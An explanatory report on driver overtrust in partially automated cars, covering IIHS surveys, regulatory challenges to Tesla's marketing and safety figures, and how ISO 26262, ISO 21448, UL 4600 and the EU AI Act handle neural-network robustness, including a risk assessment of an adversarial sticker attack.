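The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, has studied what drivers expect from systems that steer and control speed but need constant supervision. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) describes a survey of more than 2,000 drivers. Each driver answered questions about two of five system names, chosen at random, without being told the brand or anything else about the systems.

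Of the people asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. With roughly 800 answers per name, a gap of at least 15 points is too large to be due to chance. Six percent thought it would be fine to take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

Three years later, the institute surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used one of three systems, about 200 for each. None of the systems can replace a driver. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The Cadillac and Tesla figures could each be off by about seven points,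 but the gap between them and Nissan's is much too large to be due to chance.

A system's name cannot fully explain drivers' trust in it. The name "Super Cruise" had misled fewer people than "Autopilot" in 2019, yet Super Cruise owners were the most trusting. Cadillac's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. The groups of owners also differed in age and sex. Many owners had already had to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, so even experiencing a failure does not always correct a driver's expectations.

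Drivers who say they are comfortable doing something may not actually do it, and a questionnaire cannot measure how long they look away or how quickly they brake. Lockouts are slightly better evidence of behaviour, because the car triggers them when a driver keeps ignoring warnings. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said that their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, although some had confused a brief pause with a lockout.

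A small experiment from 2019 comes closer to testing whether information helps. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes and answered questions about what its assistance system was doing. Half had first received a short explanation of the dashboard icons. Most of the untrained volunteers struggled to notice when the lane-centring feature was inactive. Many of the trained ones noticed, but often could not explain why it had stopped. Most people in both groups had trouble understanding what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect. Drivers can therefore learn from training what an icon means and still not know when the sensors will fail.

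Neither survey asked whether drivers knew that glare or fog can blind a camera. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026) describes a new series of surveys on what people know about these systems, but the project runs until mid-2027.

### Official challenges to Tesla's claims

California has treated drivers' expectations as a matter of advertising law. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted a judge's finding that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and illegal. Tesla's website had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

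The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The department permanently stayed the suspension of the licence to make cars, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the suspension of the licence to sell them took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then avoided the suspension by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

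Tesla still disputes the finding and sued to overturn it on 13 February 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quotes the company as saying that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla also argues that the department never showed that the names misled consumers, according to Tech Times' *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026).

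The IIHS surveys partly support both sides. People in the 2019 survey saw only a name and none of Tesla's warnings, so their answers are a poor guide to what buyers believed. The owners surveyed in 2022 had used their cars regularly. If Tesla is right about its warnings, all of its owners in the survey had seen them, and 42% were comfortable ignoring them. But the figure for Cadillac owners was higher, so the survey cannot show that the name was the cause.

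A federal appeals court ruled that drivers could not sue Tesla as a class over its self-driving claims because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on its website (Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

The federal safety regulator, NHTSA, has also questioned what Tesla tells the public. *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* (Krisher, 2024) reports that in May 2024 NHTSA asked the company to "revisit its communications", because public statements that the cars can drive themselves conflicted with the owner's manuals. In its July 2026 letter about crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA listed 15 marketing statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asked whether each implied more automation than the system has. One of them is a claim that the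 software can drive in a blizzard, according to a Chinese summary of the letter, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

Safety statistics can raise expectations as much as a product name does. Musk and other Tesla leaders have cited figures that they say prove the software is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Researchers told Reuters that Tesla compares crashes severe enough to set off an airbag in its own cars with a national rate that includes much milder crashes. If one crash in five sets off an airbag, this method would make a car of average safety look five times safer than average. Tesla also compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many newer safety features.

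Two US senators asked NHTSA in June 2026 to examine the figures, and Tesla did not respond to a request for comment, according to CNA's *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data*. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they argue that such claims are more than marketing because they may shape how drivers use the system.

### From a sticker to a safety goal

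Carmakers use established methods to turn known dangers into requirements. They use hazard analysis for accidents and faults, and threat analysis for deliberate attacks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the two for camera networks in highly automated cars. In one of its cases, a sticker on a vehicle causes another car's network to detect an empty road.

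The threat analysis starts with what needs protection, here the list of objects that the network passes to the car's path-planning software. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the impact of the attack as high because the car could crash. They rate its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close enough to attach the sticker. Together these ratings make the risk high, so the maker should reduce it. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest adversarial training and making the network more robust to physical changes.

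The hazard analysis follows ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in car electronics. Engineers rate three things:

- severity S, from 0 to 3, is how badly people could be hurt
- exposure E, from 0 to 4, is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous
- controllability C, from 0 to 3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to prevent the harm.

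If none of the ratings is zero, the standard's table amounts to a sum:

$$S+E+C$$

A total of 10 gives level D, which has the strictest development requirements. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality control. For the sticker, Pavlitska and colleagues give controllability the worst rating, because a car at level 4 on the usual 0-to-5 automation scale does not rely on a driver to take over. From this analysis they derive the safety goal that the network must be robust against adversarial manipulation of its sensor inputs or surroundings.

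In a car with a driver, the controllability rating depends on what that driver expects. Suppose a failure could kill someone (S = 3) in a situation that arises on almost every trip (E = 4). If engineers assume that nearly all drivers would easily prevent the harm (C = 1), the total is 8 and the function needs level B. If more than a tenth of drivers would fail to prevent it, C is 3 and the function needs level D. An owner who treats the car as self-driving may not be watching the road, so the IIHS results are a reason to measure how drivers react before choosing C = 1.

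Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based their ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data or a panel of experts. The feasibility of the sticker attack is especially uncertain. The attacker must get close to the vehicle and have a pattern that works on the particular car behind it, and most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed. Those attacks were meant to hide road signs rather than vehicles, so they do not settle whether the sticker attack is feasible. A carmaker could measure its feasibility, rather than guess, by trying the attack on its own cars.

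The safety goal is also untestable as written, because it does not specify an attack or a pass mark. A testable version might require that no printed pattern up to half a metre wide, seen in daylight from 5 to 50 metres, delay detection of a stopped vehicle until it is too late to brake. The test would have to use the best patterns engineers can design with full knowledge of the network. The suggested remedy must be equally precise, because adversarial training on faint pixel changes might not help against a sticker.

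### Operating limits

A maker can also deal with a weakness by restricting the system to conditions where the weakness doesn't matter. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, which *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi, 2024) describes as the boundaries and constraints on the system's use. The domain might cover only certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. A level 4 car, for example, might drive itself only in a city centre or only below 25 miles per hour.

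Limits like these work only if the car detects when it has crossed one. In the earlier example, a network makes errors on 4% of images in clear weather and 50% in fog, or 8.6% overall if a tenth of driving is in fog. If the maker excludes fog, and the car recognises it and stops driving 95% of the time, the error rate falls to about 4.3%. If the car does so only half the time, the rate is 6.4%. A car can use a map to detect that it has left the city centre, but it often needs its cameras to detect fog or glare, the conditions in which they are least reliable.

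Operating limits offer little protection against an attacker, who can put a sticker on a vehicle in perfect weather on a permitted road. This is one reason to do a threat analysis as well.

### What the standards and EU law require

Five documents cover most of what a maker of automated cars is expected to do about robustness.

| Document | Requirement most relevant to robustness | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
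| ISO 26262 (2018 edition) | Set safety goals for hazards caused by faults in electronics and software | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Find and reduce hazards that arise without any fault, as when glare defeats a working camera | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Treat robustness as a safety property of AI components | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | Justify the safety claims made for an automated vehicle, with attention to adversarial weaknesses | Voluntary |
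| EU AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | Achieve an "appropriate" level of robustness and take measures against adversarial examples | Law for high-risk systems, but not directly for cars |

The older standards were not written for neural networks. ISO 26262 covers broken parts and programs that depart from their specification, but a network that misses a pedestrian in fog may be working as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers accidental failures of this kind, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks. The recommendations in ISO/PAS 8800 include robustness tests, redundancy and more varied training data. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning in cars, but conclude that none of the documents fully covers the weaknesses of neural networks.

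A voluntary standard can still matter, because a carmaker's contracts can require suppliers to follow it and a court can use it to judge whether a company was careful enough.

The AI Act is binding, but it applies very differently to the three uses of vision networks. It leaves cars to the EU's existing vehicle approval laws, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly, although Pavlitska and colleagues give automated driving as an example of a high-risk use under the Act. The European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

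Article 15 does cover software that police in the EU use to search for faces. The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The Act also requires the supplier to state in the instructions what accuracy and robustness the buyer can expect and which foreseeable circumstances could reduce them. This information is close to what the engineer in the 2020 interviews wanted to know.

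None of the five documents sets a maximum error rate for a vision network. ISO 26262 does set a target for random hardware failures, which at level D is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Nobody could apply that figure to single images, since a network that gets 99.9% of them right still makes a mistake about every 33 seconds at 30 images a second. Most of these mistakes do no harm, so a useful limit would have to apply to the whole car, for example to how often it fails to brake for a pedestrian at night.

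Safety rules mostly require evidence rather than a pass on a fixed test. Under ISO 21448, the maker chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to show that the car meets them. UL 4600 requires a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence for each claim. This has an advantage over a fixed test, because developers can tune a network to pass a known test without making it safer, as happened with several defences on public leaderboards. But it depends on how well people check the argument, and a maker that never tested its network against stickers may have no evidence that they are a problem. A buyer who wants the fixed robustness standard that Hyatt and Lee proposed would still have to write it into a contract.
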